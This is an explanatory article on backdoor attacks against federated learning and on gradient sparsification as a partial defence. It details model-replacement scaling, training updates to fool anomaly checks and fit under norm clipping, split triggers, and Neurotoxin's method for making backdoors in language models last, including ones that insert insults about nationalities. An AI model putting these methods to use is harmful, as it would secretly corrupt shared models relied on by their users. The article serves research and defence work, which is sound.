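# Backdoor attacks on federated learning and gradient sparsification as a partial defence

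## What are federated learning, backdoors and gradient sparsification?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by several parties, without gathering the data in one place. Each party computes on its own data and shares only the results, such as proposed changes to the model. This protects privacy, but it also prevents others from inspecting a party's data to check whether it trained honestly. A dishonest party can therefore teach the shared model a hidden response to certain inputs, called a backdoor. One defence researchers have tried is gradient sparsification, which passes on only the largest of the numbers that training produces. If it worked, it would be convenient, because it adds little overhead and engineers already use it to save bandwidth.

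### Horizontal federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. A keyboard that predicts the next word would improve by learning from what people type, but that includes passwords and private messages. So the phones, called clients, keep their data, and a central server keeps the model. The clients all have the same kind of data about different people or events. This is called horizontal federated learning because, in a table with a row for each record and a column for each feature, each client would hold a set of rows.

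The model is a neural network, in effect a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as w. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a score for how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter changes. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch.

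A round of FederatedAveraging (usually FedAvg), the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, starts when the server picks a random set of clients and sends them the current parameters wₜ. Each chosen client k runs gradient descent on its own records for a few passes and arrives at slightly different parameters wₖ. It sends back the difference, its update Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the model:

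wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

Here nₖ is the number of records at client k, and n is the total across the clients chosen for that round. Suppose three clients hold 100, 300 and 600 records, and their updates to one parameter are +0.5, −0.1 and +0.2. The server moves that parameter by 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.14.

The client with 100 records proposed a change of 0.5, and a tenth of it went into the model. Averaging over more clients dilutes each update much further. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) consider a population of ten million or more phones realistic, with 100 to 1,000 of them taking part in each round. An attacker has to overcome this averaging, and the crudest way is to multiply the update before sending it, which is called model replacement.

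The server may not see the individual updates. Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, because a single update can reveal a good deal about the data used to compute it. Defences that need to inspect updates one at a time cannot work with secure aggregation.

### Vertical federated learning

Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*, give the example of a bank that wants a better model of credit risk and an online shop that has many of the same customers. The bank knows, say, who repaid their loans, and the shop knows what they buy, but neither will share its records. If those records were in one table with a row for each shared customer, the bank and the shop would each hold some of the columns. The bank is the active party because it has the labels, the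 right answers that the model must learn to predict. The shop is a passive party, which supplies features and sees no labels.

The two first find their common customers by private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that keeps the rest of each customer list hidden. A survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), *Vertical Federated Learning*, sets out the training procedure, and for the bank and the shop one step of it goes like this:

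1. The shop runs its own network on the purchase records of a batch of customers. For each customer the network produces a vector H, the embedding, perhaps 32 numbers long. The shop sends these vectors to the bank.
2. The bank computes embeddings from its own features, combines them with the shop's, makes a prediction for each customer and compares it with the label. This gives the loss ℓ.
3. The bank updates its own parameters. It also computes ∂ℓ/∂H, the gradient of the loss with respect to the shop's embeddings, and returns it to the shop.
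4. The shop applies the chain rule, ∂ℓ/∂θ = Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂Hᵢ)(∂Hᵢ/∂θ), where i runs over the customers in the batch, to get the gradient for its own parameters θ. It then takes a step of gradient descent.

In the simplest designs, the bank adds up the embeddings and applies a fixed function to the sum. In others, it feeds them into further network layers, which it trains along with the rest of the model.

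The shop never receives the labels. Its only information about them comes from the returned gradients, which depend on the labels because the direction that lowers the loss depends on the right answer. The shop's embedding goes into every prediction, whereas a phone's update is averaged with those of a thousand others. After training, a horizontal client has a copy of the whole model and can use it alone, but the bank must ask the shop for an embedding each time it scores a new customer. A dishonest shop can therefore act both during training and when the bank uses the model.

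### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The pattern or feature that activates it is called the trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied customers who pay an outside firm to train a network. They built a classifier for American street signs that mistook stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs had a particular sticker on them, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% accuracy on ordinary images.

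The attacker usually adds the trigger to some training examples, changes their labels to the target (the answer the attacker wants) and trains the model on these together with correctly labelled examples. The correct examples keep the model accurate on its normal task and help it learn to give the target answer only when the trigger is present.

A pixel-pattern trigger is a fixed mark, such as a small cross in the corner of an image, that the attacker must add to the input when the model is in use. A semantic backdoor responds to a feature already present in the input, so the attacker doesn't need to alter it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. Anyone's photograph of a purple car will trigger this backdoor. An attacker who wants more control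 can choose a feature that only the attacker will supply, such as an unusual hat. In text, a backdoored word predictor might suggest a particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is".

Edge-case backdoors, which Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Attack of the Tails*, use inputs that are genuine but rare, such as photographs of aeroplanes in Southwest Airlines colours, labelled "truck". They call a set of labelled examples a p-edge-case set if each input in it has probability at most p under the input distribution, where p is small but above zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur naturally are easier to detect. Edge-case backdoors differ from other semantic backdoors mostly in their rarity. If a backdoor uses purple cars, many honest clients may have correctly labelled pictures of one, and their training pulls the model back towards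 the right answer, whereas very few clients will have pictures of the Southwest aeroplanes.

Most backdoor experiments on federated learning have used corner patches and other artificial marks as triggers. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) instead used an image-editing model to add sunglasses to faces in a hair-colour classification task, and placed a small blue cap symbol above stop signs. These backdoors worked under plain averaging and under four aggregation rules meant to resist malicious updates. Herath and colleagues conclude that testing only with patches can make a defence look better than it is.

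Backdoor attacks differ from attacks meant to make the model fail. In an untargeted attack, as Sun and colleagues use the term, the adversary only wants the model to do badly at its main task. In Byzantine attacks, some participants send arbitrary or hostile values, often to keep training from converging. Such damage is comparatively easy to notice. A backdoor attacker needs the model to do its main task well, because otherwise nobody will deploy it and the trigger will be useless.

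### Measuring a backdoor

Experiments therefore report two numbers. Main-task accuracy, which many papers call clean accuracy, is the share of ordinary inputs that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that receive the attacker's chosen output. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, a review of backdoor attacks by several cooperating clients, specify that attack success rate should exclude inputs that truly belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", a model with no backdoor will call a bird with a sticker on it a bird, so that output is not evidence of a backdoor. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would have an attack success rate of 10% if such inputs were counted.

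A successful attack has a high attack success rate and high main-task accuracy. A successful defence lowers the attack success rate while keeping main-task accuracy about the same. Both numbers are needed because a model that has learned nothing also doesn't respond to the trigger.

The usual check on a trained model is to measure its main-task accuracy on a validation set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training. This check is almost bound to miss a backdoor, because a trigger the attacker invented appears in none of the examples and a naturally occurring one appears in too few to change the average much. In one of the experiments by Liu, Yi and Chen, on labelled web images with accompanying text, the trigger was a single text feature found in 102 of the 40,000 test examples. Even if the model got all 102 wrong, accuracy would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point.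 A defender who knew the trigger could measure the attack success rate directly, but the attacker has no reason to disclose the trigger.

### Gradient sparsification and error feedback

Sparsifying a vector means setting most of its entries to zero. Top-k sparsification keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. The drop rate is the share of entries set to zero, which is 1 − k/d for a vector with d entries.

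With a six-entry gradient and k = 2, the first round below keeps the entries 0.9 and −0.7 and sets the other four to zero, a drop rate of 67%. Plain sparsification discards the original values of those four. Error feedback stores them and adds them to the next round's gradient before choosing the largest entries again.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: gradient | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
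| Round 1: sent | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| Round 1: stored | 0 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Round 2: new gradient | 0.45 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Round 2: new gradient plus store | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.15 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Round 2: sent | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Round 2: stored | 0.45 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | −0.4 | 0 |

With the store, entries 3 and 6 are sent one round late, at their accumulated size. Without it, entries 1 and 5 would have been selected again in the second round, with values 0.45 and −0.4, and entries 3 and 6 would never have been sent.

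Engineers devised gradient sparsification to save bandwidth. When many machines train a network together, they spend much of their time exchanging gradients. Lin, Han and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Gradient Compression* that 99.9% of this exchange was redundant. For ResNet-50, a common image network, they cut the gradient that each machine sends from 97 megabytes to 0.35 without losing accuracy. Sparsification with only a store of unsent entries lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on a standard image benchmark, and they needed several refinements to recover it. One difficulty is delay, because most parameters change only once every 600 to 1,000 steps when machines drop 99.9% of gradient entries.

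Error feedback goes back at least to a 2014 scheme that compressed each gradient entry to a single bit. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, proved under standard assumptions that training with it converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient descent. They explain that with error feedback, compression delays parts of the gradient but does not lose them. This helps accuracy but can weaken the defence, because a small malicious push on a parameter, if it always points the same way, will also build up in the store of unsent values until it is large enough to be sent.

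Sparsification was first used to reduce communication, and research on privacy led to its use as a defence. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) showed that someone who receives a gradient can often reconstruct the training images or sentences that produced it, by adjusting dummy data until its gradient matches. Of the countermeasures they tried, setting the smallest entries of the gradient to zero worked best, and removing a little over 20% of the entries was enough. A year later, Liu, Yi and Chen cited this result as a reason to try sparsification against backdoors. However, Zhu and colleagues wanted to stop people from extracting private data from a gradient, whereas a backdoor attacker wants to insert hidden behaviour into the model. Their result is therefore at most a hint that sparsification could work against backdoors, and the case for using it that way has to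 rest on experiments with backdoors.

### Where sparsification can take place

In vertical federated learning, the active party can sparsify the gradients it returns. In the version Liu, Yi and Chen tested, the bank sends the shop only the largest entries of ∂ℓ/∂H and stores the rest itself. Because the bank does the sparsifying and is honest in this scenario, the shop cannot switch the defence off. But the defence restricts only what the shop receives, so the shop's embeddings still reach the bank in full.

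In horizontal federated learning, the server can sparsify the combined update after averaging, as Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021) do in *SparseFed*. Each round then changes only k parameters of the shared model, regardless of what any client sent. Clients still upload complete updates, so this saves no upload bandwidth.

Defenders often pair sparsification with norm clipping, in which the server shrinks any update longer than a limit M to length M. Length here means the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. In the version that Sun and colleagues tested, the server divides each update Δ by max(1, ‖Δ‖/M), which shrinks all the entries of a long update in proportion and leaves short updates unchanged.

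Finally, each client can sparsify its own upload by sending only the values and positions of its k largest entries. This is the usual arrangement when the purpose is to save bandwidth, and *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) still describes it as standard. The paper gives k/d = 0.3% as an example, which is 3,000 entries for a model with a million parameters. Clients mostly pick different positions, so the combined update has many more non-zero entries than any one upload.

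A dishonest client can exploit this defence because it runs its own sparsifier. The server can reject an upload with more than k entries, but without the client's data it cannot check that the entries it accepts are the largest ones from an honestly computed update. In each round, the attacker can therefore send whichever k entries best serve the backdoor.

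## How can one client plant a backdoor in a shared model?

The simplest attack is for a client to poison its own data, train as instructed and send back the resulting update. Under federated averaging this usually fails. Averaging lets only a small part of the backdoor into the shared model, and over the next rounds the updates of honest clients erase it. (Neurotoxin, a later attack, tries to slow this erasure by keeping the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change.)

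In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested an attack that used only poisoned data. One of ten clients, taking part in every round, tried to make the shared model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. It added 1,000 copies of the picture, labelled "sneaker", to its training data. The attack had no effect on the shared model.

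But a client that has taken over its own software doesn't have to send the update that training produced.

### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out what the attacker should send. They write the server's averaging step as

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − wₜ)

The sum runs over the clients taking part in the round. The symbol n is the number of clients in the whole system, not the number of records as in the FedAvg formula above. All clients have equal weight. The server's learning rate η sets how far the model moves in each round.

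The attacker starts from the current model wₜ and trains a model X that does the main task well and also contains the backdoor. It wants the server's next model to be X. Setting wₜ₊₁ = X and solving for the attacker's own submission, wₐ, gives

wₐ = wₜ + (n/η)(X − wₜ) − Σ_honest (wᵢ − wₜ)

The attacker cannot see the honest updates in the last term. When the model is close to convergence, however, clients have already learned what their data have in common. Their remaining updates mostly reflect peculiarities of each client's data, point in different directions and roughly cancel. Dropping the last term leaves

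wₐ ≈ wₜ + (n/η)(X − wₜ)

So the attacker multiplies its change by n/η, which undoes the server's scaling by η/n.

Suppose a model has one parameter, all ten clients take part, and η = 1. The parameter is 0.50 and the attacker wants it to be 0.90. If the attacker submits 0.90 and the nine honest clients submit 0.50, the average is only 0.54. To replace the model, the attacker multiplies its change of 0.40 by ten and submits 0.50 + 4.00 = 4.50. The average is then (4.50 + 9 × 0.50)/10 = 0.90. If the honest clients were still learning and each submitted 0.60, the average would be 0.99, and the attacker would overshoot. The attack therefore works best late in training.

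Norm clipping weakens the attack. If the server limits every update to at most 0.5, the attacker's update shrinks from 4.00 to 0.5 and moves the model by 0.05, to 0.55. The attacker would have moved it almost as far without scaling the update.

An attacker who doesn't know n and η can raise the scaling factor each round and check whether the shared model contains the backdoor. The factor need not be exact. In a word-prediction test, factors well below n/η still gave high backdoor accuracy, and larger ones did not ruin the model.

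Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried model replacement with a scaling factor of 100 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. There were 100 clients, and ten took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify certain cars as birds. The dataset has 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of a striped wall, and only the attacker had them. The attacker kept three of each kind for testing and mixed the rest with ordinary pictures, putting 20 in each batch of 64.

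A single submission immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% and left main-task accuracy unchanged. Poisoned data without scaling failed to introduce the backdoor in one round. When the attacker could take part repeatedly, model replacement with 1% of clients worked as well as poisoned data alone with 20%. However, the test images were 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so these results are weak evidence of how the model would classify a new green car.

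The word-prediction experiment is closer to the phone keyboards that federated learning was meant for. Each of 83,293 Reddit users served as a client, and 100 took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to suggest "delicious" after a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is", and computed the loss only on that last word so that training changed little else in the model. Eight compromised clients, about 0.01% of the total, were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. The model's accuracy on ordinary text is at most about 20%. Data poisoning would need far more clients, though Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of clients, about 2,000, in another. One attacker could also plant ten such phrases in a single submission, with at least 90% accuracy on each, while reducing accuracy on the main task by less than 1%.

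### Making the update look ordinary

Scaling an update a hundredfold makes it conspicuous if the server can inspect updates one by one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues therefore let the attacker train against the server's check. Its loss becomes

αL_class + (1 − α)L_ano

where L_class measures errors on the main task and the backdoor together, and L_ano measures how unusual the model looks to the server's anomaly detector. The attacker chooses α to trade one against the other.

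Bhagoji and colleagues also scale up the update, but only the part that serves the attack, which they multiply by the inverse of the client's weight in the average. They consider two checks a server might run. The server could add each client's update to the current model separately and test whether the result is much less accurate on validation data than the model built from the other updates. It could also measure how far each update lies from the others.

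The plain boosted attack succeeded on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes. By the fourth round, the shared model classified the chosen sandal as a sneaker with a confidence of 0.99. But both checks could have caught the attack, because the attacker's model did badly on ordinary pictures and its update was much sparser than an honest one. That sparsity suggests that limiting each upload to k entries would barely hinder such an attacker.

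Adding the main-task loss and a penalty for distance to the attacker's objective got its model past a 10% accuracy threshold in 10 of 15 rounds. To pass more often, Bhagoji and colleagues separated the goals. In each pass of local training, the attacker

1. takes a step towards the wrong label for the chosen picture;
2. multiplies the resulting change by the boost factor and adds it to its local model;
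3. takes ten steps that improve accuracy on its ordinary data and bring its update closer to the average honest update of the previous round.

It then repeats the cycle from the new parameters. This alternating attack was slower at first, with a confidence of 0.34 in the third round and 0.88 in the fourth. But it passed the accuracy check, and its updates were about as far from the honest updates as the honest updates were from each other. When the attacker also estimated the other clients' next updates from their previous ones, confidence reached 1.0 in the fourth round.

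The experiment used one chosen picture, and in the runs with ten clients the attacker took part in every round. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that boosting in this way makes the model forget the backdoor quickly, so the attacker has to keep taking part. Bhagoji and colleagues reply that replacing the whole model doesn't work before it has converged. Both criticisms can hold, since model replacement needs a late round and the alternating attack needs many rounds.

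### Do clipping and noise stop the attack?

A server that clips updates limits the size of every update, so it doesn't have to decide which ones are malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested clipping on their word predictor, with 1,000 clients per round and random noise added after averaging. The attacker knew the limit and scaled its update only up to it. The attack still worked when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round, and limits tight enough to stop it greatly reduced accuracy on the main task. Some phrases were harder to plant than others. Making the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "amazing" required an update of length 37, while the rarer word "palatable" required one of length 90.

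Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people. Each person was treated as a client with about 100 images, and thirty clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read sevens by particular writers as ones. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled sevens by the same writers, which earlier experiments had left out.

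The attacker is assumed to know M, the length above which the server clips updates. If the attacker has to multiply its update by β for it to survive averaging, it can train with projected gradient descent. Whenever the local model moves further than M/β from the shared model, the attacker pulls it back to that distance. The multiplied update then has length at most M, so the server doesn't clip it. With 30 clients per round, β = 30 and M = 3, the attacker has to fit its backdoor into a change of length at most 0.1.

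Even with one attacker in every round, limiting the length of each update to 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected the main task, since about 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 did not stop the attack by itself but worked better with a small amount of random noise, much less than privacy protection would require. Without any defence, the attack weakened when the attacker controlled fewer than 1% of clients, and it became harder as the number of targeted writers rose from 10 to 50.

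In an independent reproduction in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), backdoor accuracy on EMNIST reached about 88% after 300 rounds without a defence. Clipping with a limit of 5 and adding weak noise reduced it to 16%. The defence worked less well on text. With clipping alone, three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments still had 60% to 70% accuracy. On a task that classified tweets as positive or negative, clipping left backdoor accuracy at 43%, and adding noise lowered it only to 35%.

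Sun and colleagues had themselves warned that a better attack might exist, particularly one spread over several rounds. Wang and colleagues supplied one with edge-case backdoors, which they tried on five tasks:

| Task | Clients | Per round | Edge-case inputs | Attacker's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines aeroplanes | "truck" |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | Sevens from old Swedish church records | "1" |
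| ImageNet photographs | 1,000 | 10 | People in certain ethnic dress | An unrelated label |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "negative" |
| Next word on Reddit | 80,000 | 100 | Phrases about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

The study compared three attackers with different powers. The weakest could only change its data and had to train normally. A stronger one used projected gradient descent to stay within a distance δ of the shared model, and the strongest also scaled its update as far as δ allowed. In tests against defences, the attacker took part once every ten rounds.

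With a well-chosen δ, the attackers who controlled their own training got past every defence tested, including clipping. The attacker who could only poison data also got past clipping, but on the photographs it failed against two robust aggregation rules, which replace the plain average. Adding noise reduced the backdoor, but enough noise also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, most of all on correctly labelled Southwest aeroplanes.

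Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of data poisoning in earlier experiments partly to the mix of examples in the attacker's dataset. The backdoor was weak when the dataset contained too few edge cases or only edge cases. The attack worked well when they made up somewhat more than half of the examples. Smaller networks were harder to backdoor than larger ones but did worse on the main task.

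In the most informative experiment, honest clients also held some of the edge-case examples, correctly labelled. On all five tasks, the attack weakened as their share of these examples rose from none to half to 90%, though at half it was still fairly strong. This largely explains why the two groups disagree. Both let the attacker know the limit and train within it, but honest clients in Sun and colleagues' experiment could correct the backdoor, whereas an edge-case attacker picks inputs that almost no other client has.

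The one-parameter example shows why that matters. Clipping held the attacker to 0.05 per round, but the attacker needs a total of only 0.40, which takes eight rounds if nobody pushes the parameter back in between. Clipping only slows the attack, so updates trained on honest data have to counteract it.

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that small changes can be enough. It starts from adversarial examples, inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice but a model gets them wrong. Suppose that alterations of size at most ε would make a fully connected network give the attacker's label to each of N chosen inputs. Under a technical condition on the network's internal values, there is then a change to the weights of one layer that produces the same labels on the unaltered inputs and keeps the correct answers on a given set of ordinary examples. Its size is at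 most

ε√N / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's inputs, a measure of how distinct the examples look to the layer. The proof also gives a lower limit, which grows when the chosen inputs resemble ordinary ones. That is another reason to choose unusual inputs.

Ordinary networks have adversarial examples, so a defender cannot expect backdoored weights to be far from the model's current weights. But the theorem only shows that suitable weights exist, not that an attacker can reach them by training or that they would survive later updates from honest clients.

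More recent results also vary with the task. Lian and colleagues tested clipping with weak noise against four attackers among 100 clients, using a small patch as the trigger. At the end of the attack, its success rate was 0.4% on handwritten digits, 66% on Fashion-MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10. Clipping takes little computation and is sometimes enough, but a good result on digits is poor evidence that it will work on other tasks.

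Clipping is also harder to combine with secure aggregation, because the server cannot measure each update's length. Sun and colleagues suggest a possible solution using range proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that a hidden number lies within a limit. In 2019, however, nobody had an efficient way to include them.

### Splitting the trigger among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can split a trigger among them, as Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) did in *DBA* (distributed backdoor attack). In their image experiments, the trigger was a group of four short white bars near the top left corner. Each of four malicious clients trained with only one bar, and the attacker later used all four together. This was meant to make each update look less suspicious while the shared model combined what it learned from each client. In an experiment with loan records, three clients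 each altered two of the six features that made up the trigger.

Xie and colleagues reported that the split attack was stronger, lasted longer and got past robust aggregation rules more easily. On MNIST, another set of handwritten digits, the four clients sent scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, one client with the complete trigger sent a scaled update in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split backdoor still worked on 89% of triggered images, while the single-client backdoor worked on 21%.

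The researchers had kept the total number of altered pixels about equal, but the split attack sent four malicious updates and the single attacker sent only one. In an appendix, they let the single attacker send four updates, each trained with a quarter as many poisoned examples per batch. The split attack then did better on the loan records and MNIST, but worse on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. When they instead trained each update on a quarter of the attacker's dataset, the split attack again lasted longer on all the image sets. They considered the comparison unfair to the split attack because it let the same client attack four times.

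Many later papers adopted the original conclusion. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues reviewed nineteen studies of attacks by cooperating clients and found none that compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the complete one. They ran the missing comparison in 875 training runs, most of them with four malicious clients among 100, and measured

- one attacker with the complete trigger;
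- four attackers, each with the complete trigger;
- four attackers, each with one piece.

Increasing the number of attackers from one to four, or to fourteen in some runs, raised the attack success rate in every repetition. The average increase was 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers, with the same amount of tuning, changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. So most of the advantage came from having more malicious updates.

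They then repeated the staggered attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 rounds without the attackers, the split backdoor retained 8.5 points more than a backdoor from one client that had attacked once, which agrees with Xie and colleagues. But a backdoor from four clients that each used the complete trigger retained 22.8 points more than the single client's. A backdoor from one client that attacked four times came within 6.1 points of the one from those four clients, so an attacker who is chosen often enough hardly needs other clients to help.

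Splitting helped when the pieces were far apart. With a bar in each corner of the image, the split backdoor on CIFAR-10 was 16.6 points stronger than the complete one after 100 honest rounds, and it was stronger in all five repetitions. With the bars close together, as in the original attack, it was 9.6 points weaker. Xie and colleagues had instead found that pieces in the four corners gave a weak backdoor, which they attributed to image networks processing small neighbourhoods of pixels at a time. They used a few scaled updates and Lian and colleagues used many unscaled ones, but neither group tested whether this explains the disagreement. Lian and colleagues also added the corner runs after seeing their main results, so the finding needs a fresh test.

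The split attack doesn't seem to teach the model one combined trigger. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as well as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of 60 models trained on pieces, one piece alone succeeded on at least 80% of images. A defender who tests only the complete trigger could therefore declare a model clean while a single piece still works. When Lian and colleagues tried to repair such models, the pieces stopped working along with the whole trigger. But none of fifteen published papers that had used the split attack as a test had checked whether single pieces still worked.

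## Why do some backdoors last after the attacker has left?

Training usually continues after an attacker stops taking part, and a backdoor that worked perfectly at that point may fail a few dozen rounds later. Honest clients erase it without knowing it exists, because their own training keeps changing the parameters it depends on.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Neurotoxin* with a simplified case in which the attacker has changed a single parameter. Suppose the attacker raised it from 0.50 to 0.90, as in the earlier example, and then left. If the honest clients' task works best with the parameter at 0.50, their gradients push it back down, and any round may push it far enough to erase the backdoor. The chance of survival therefore falls with every round. If each round had a 5% chance of erasing the backdoor, the chance of survival would drop below one half after 14 rounds,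 or after 69 rounds if the chance were 1%. If the honest task didn't depend on the parameter, the honest clients' gradients for it would be zero and the parameter would stay at 0.90.

This is an intuition, not a proof, since a real backdoor involves many parameters and usually fades gradually. But it suggests two ways to make a backdoor last. Edge-case attacks use inputs so rare that few honest clients have data to correct the model's response to them. Zhang and colleagues' Neurotoxin attack instead alters parameters that honest clients rarely change.

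### Measuring durability

To compare attacks, Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as

l = max{t : α(θₜ, D̂) > κ}

A backdoor's lifespan is the last round t in which the shared model θₜ has a backdoor accuracy α above the threshold κ. Here t counts rounds from the first one without the attacker, and α is measured on the test set D̂. The threshold is normally 50%, but it is 75% for tasks with only two possible answers, because guessing already gives 50% on those.

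Lifespans from different papers are often not comparable. *SDBA* (2024), which describes another durable attack, counts from the start of the attack and uses thresholds of 50%, 30% and 3% for its text model. A backdoor that takes 40 rounds to plant and lasts 67 more would have a lifespan of 67 rounds counted from the end of the attack, but about 107 counted from the start. Other papers report the success rate that remains after a fixed number of honest rounds. Twelve of the nineteen studies of cooperating attackers that Lian and colleagues reviewed report no rounds without the attackers, so their success rates are not evidence of durability.

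### Neurotoxin

Most of the length of an honest gradient comes from a small share of its coordinates, or entries. Honest clients will probably change these parameters most in later rounds too, so the attacker leaves them alone. In each attack round, the attacker

1. takes the previous round's combined update as an estimate of the next honest gradient;
2. lists the coordinates with the largest absolute values, for example the top 5%;
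3. trains on its poisoned data, setting the gradient to zero at the listed coordinates in every step;
4. sends the resulting update to the server.

In the earlier example of sparsification, the gradient was (0.9, −0.1, 0.4, 0.05, −0.7, 0.3), and entries 1 and 5 account for 83% of its squared length. An attacker whose own gradient is (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.6, −0.1) sets those two entries to zero to avoid them, and trains with (0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.1).

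Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks: two in next-word prediction, two in sentiment classification of tweets and film reviews, and six in image classification. They simulated between 1,000 and 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. During the attack, which lasted at least 40 rounds, one of the ten was malicious. The server clipped updates at the tightest limit that didn't interfere with normal training. They compared the method with the same attack without the restriction on coordinates.

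In the main test, a small language model trained on Reddit comments learned to continue phrases such as "People in Athens are" with an insult. After a 40-round attack, backdoor accuracy stayed above 50% for 67 rounds with Neurotoxin and for 11 with the baseline. The corresponding figures were 70 and 17 rounds for phrases about skin colour, and 54 and 18 for phrases about roads in various places. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than one percentage point.

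Durability depended on the share of coordinates that the attacker avoided. These are the lifespans, in rounds, after attacks of 80 rounds:

| Share avoided | Nationality phrases | Skin-colour phrases | Road phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (baseline) | 44 | 78 | 124 |
| 1% | 131 | 120 | 302 |
| 3% | 122 | 187 | 292 |
| 5% | 197 | 123 | 235 |
| 15% | 132 | 22 | 51 |
| 25% | 49 | 4 | 24 |
| 35% | 40 | 1 | 11 |
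| 45% | 6 | 1 | 16 |

Avoiding 1% to 5% of the coordinates made the backdoor more durable than the baseline for all three sets of phrases. Avoiding many more usually made it less durable, because the attacker had too few parameters left to teach the model the backdoor. An attacker therefore has to choose the share with some care, though it can test values in a simulation on its own data.

Attacking for longer also made the baseline more durable. When the attack lasted 100 rounds instead of 40, the baseline's lifespans rose from 11, 17 and 18 rounds to 55, 108 and 159. Neurotoxin's lead on the road phrases shrank, with a lifespan of 173 rounds to the baseline's 159, so the sixfold advantage in the first test is partly a result of the short attack. Neurotoxin still lasted longer than the baseline with more clients. With 100 clients per round, one of them malicious during a 150-round attack,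 its lifespan was 154 rounds and the baseline's was 56.

Gains on the other tasks were uneven. When the attacker relabelled pictures of one class as another, Neurotoxin raised the backdoor's lifespan from 116 to 279 rounds on CIFAR-10 and from 943 to 1,723 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Honest clients have fewer pictures of each class in CIFAR-100, so they correct the backdoor more slowly. Neurotoxin helped little on film reviews or with GPT-2, a language model of 120 million parameters, because the baseline attack already did well. The GPT-2 backdoors also faded less than those in the smaller language model, which suggests that honest training may be less effective at removing backdoors from large models.

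The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, supports the explanation of why Neurotoxin works. It measures how sharply the backdoor's loss can curve upwards as the parameters move. In a CIFAR-10 test with 5% of coordinates avoided, it fell from 899 to 210, meaning the backdoor was less sensitive to parameter changes, and the backdoor's lifespan rose from 116 to 405 rounds.

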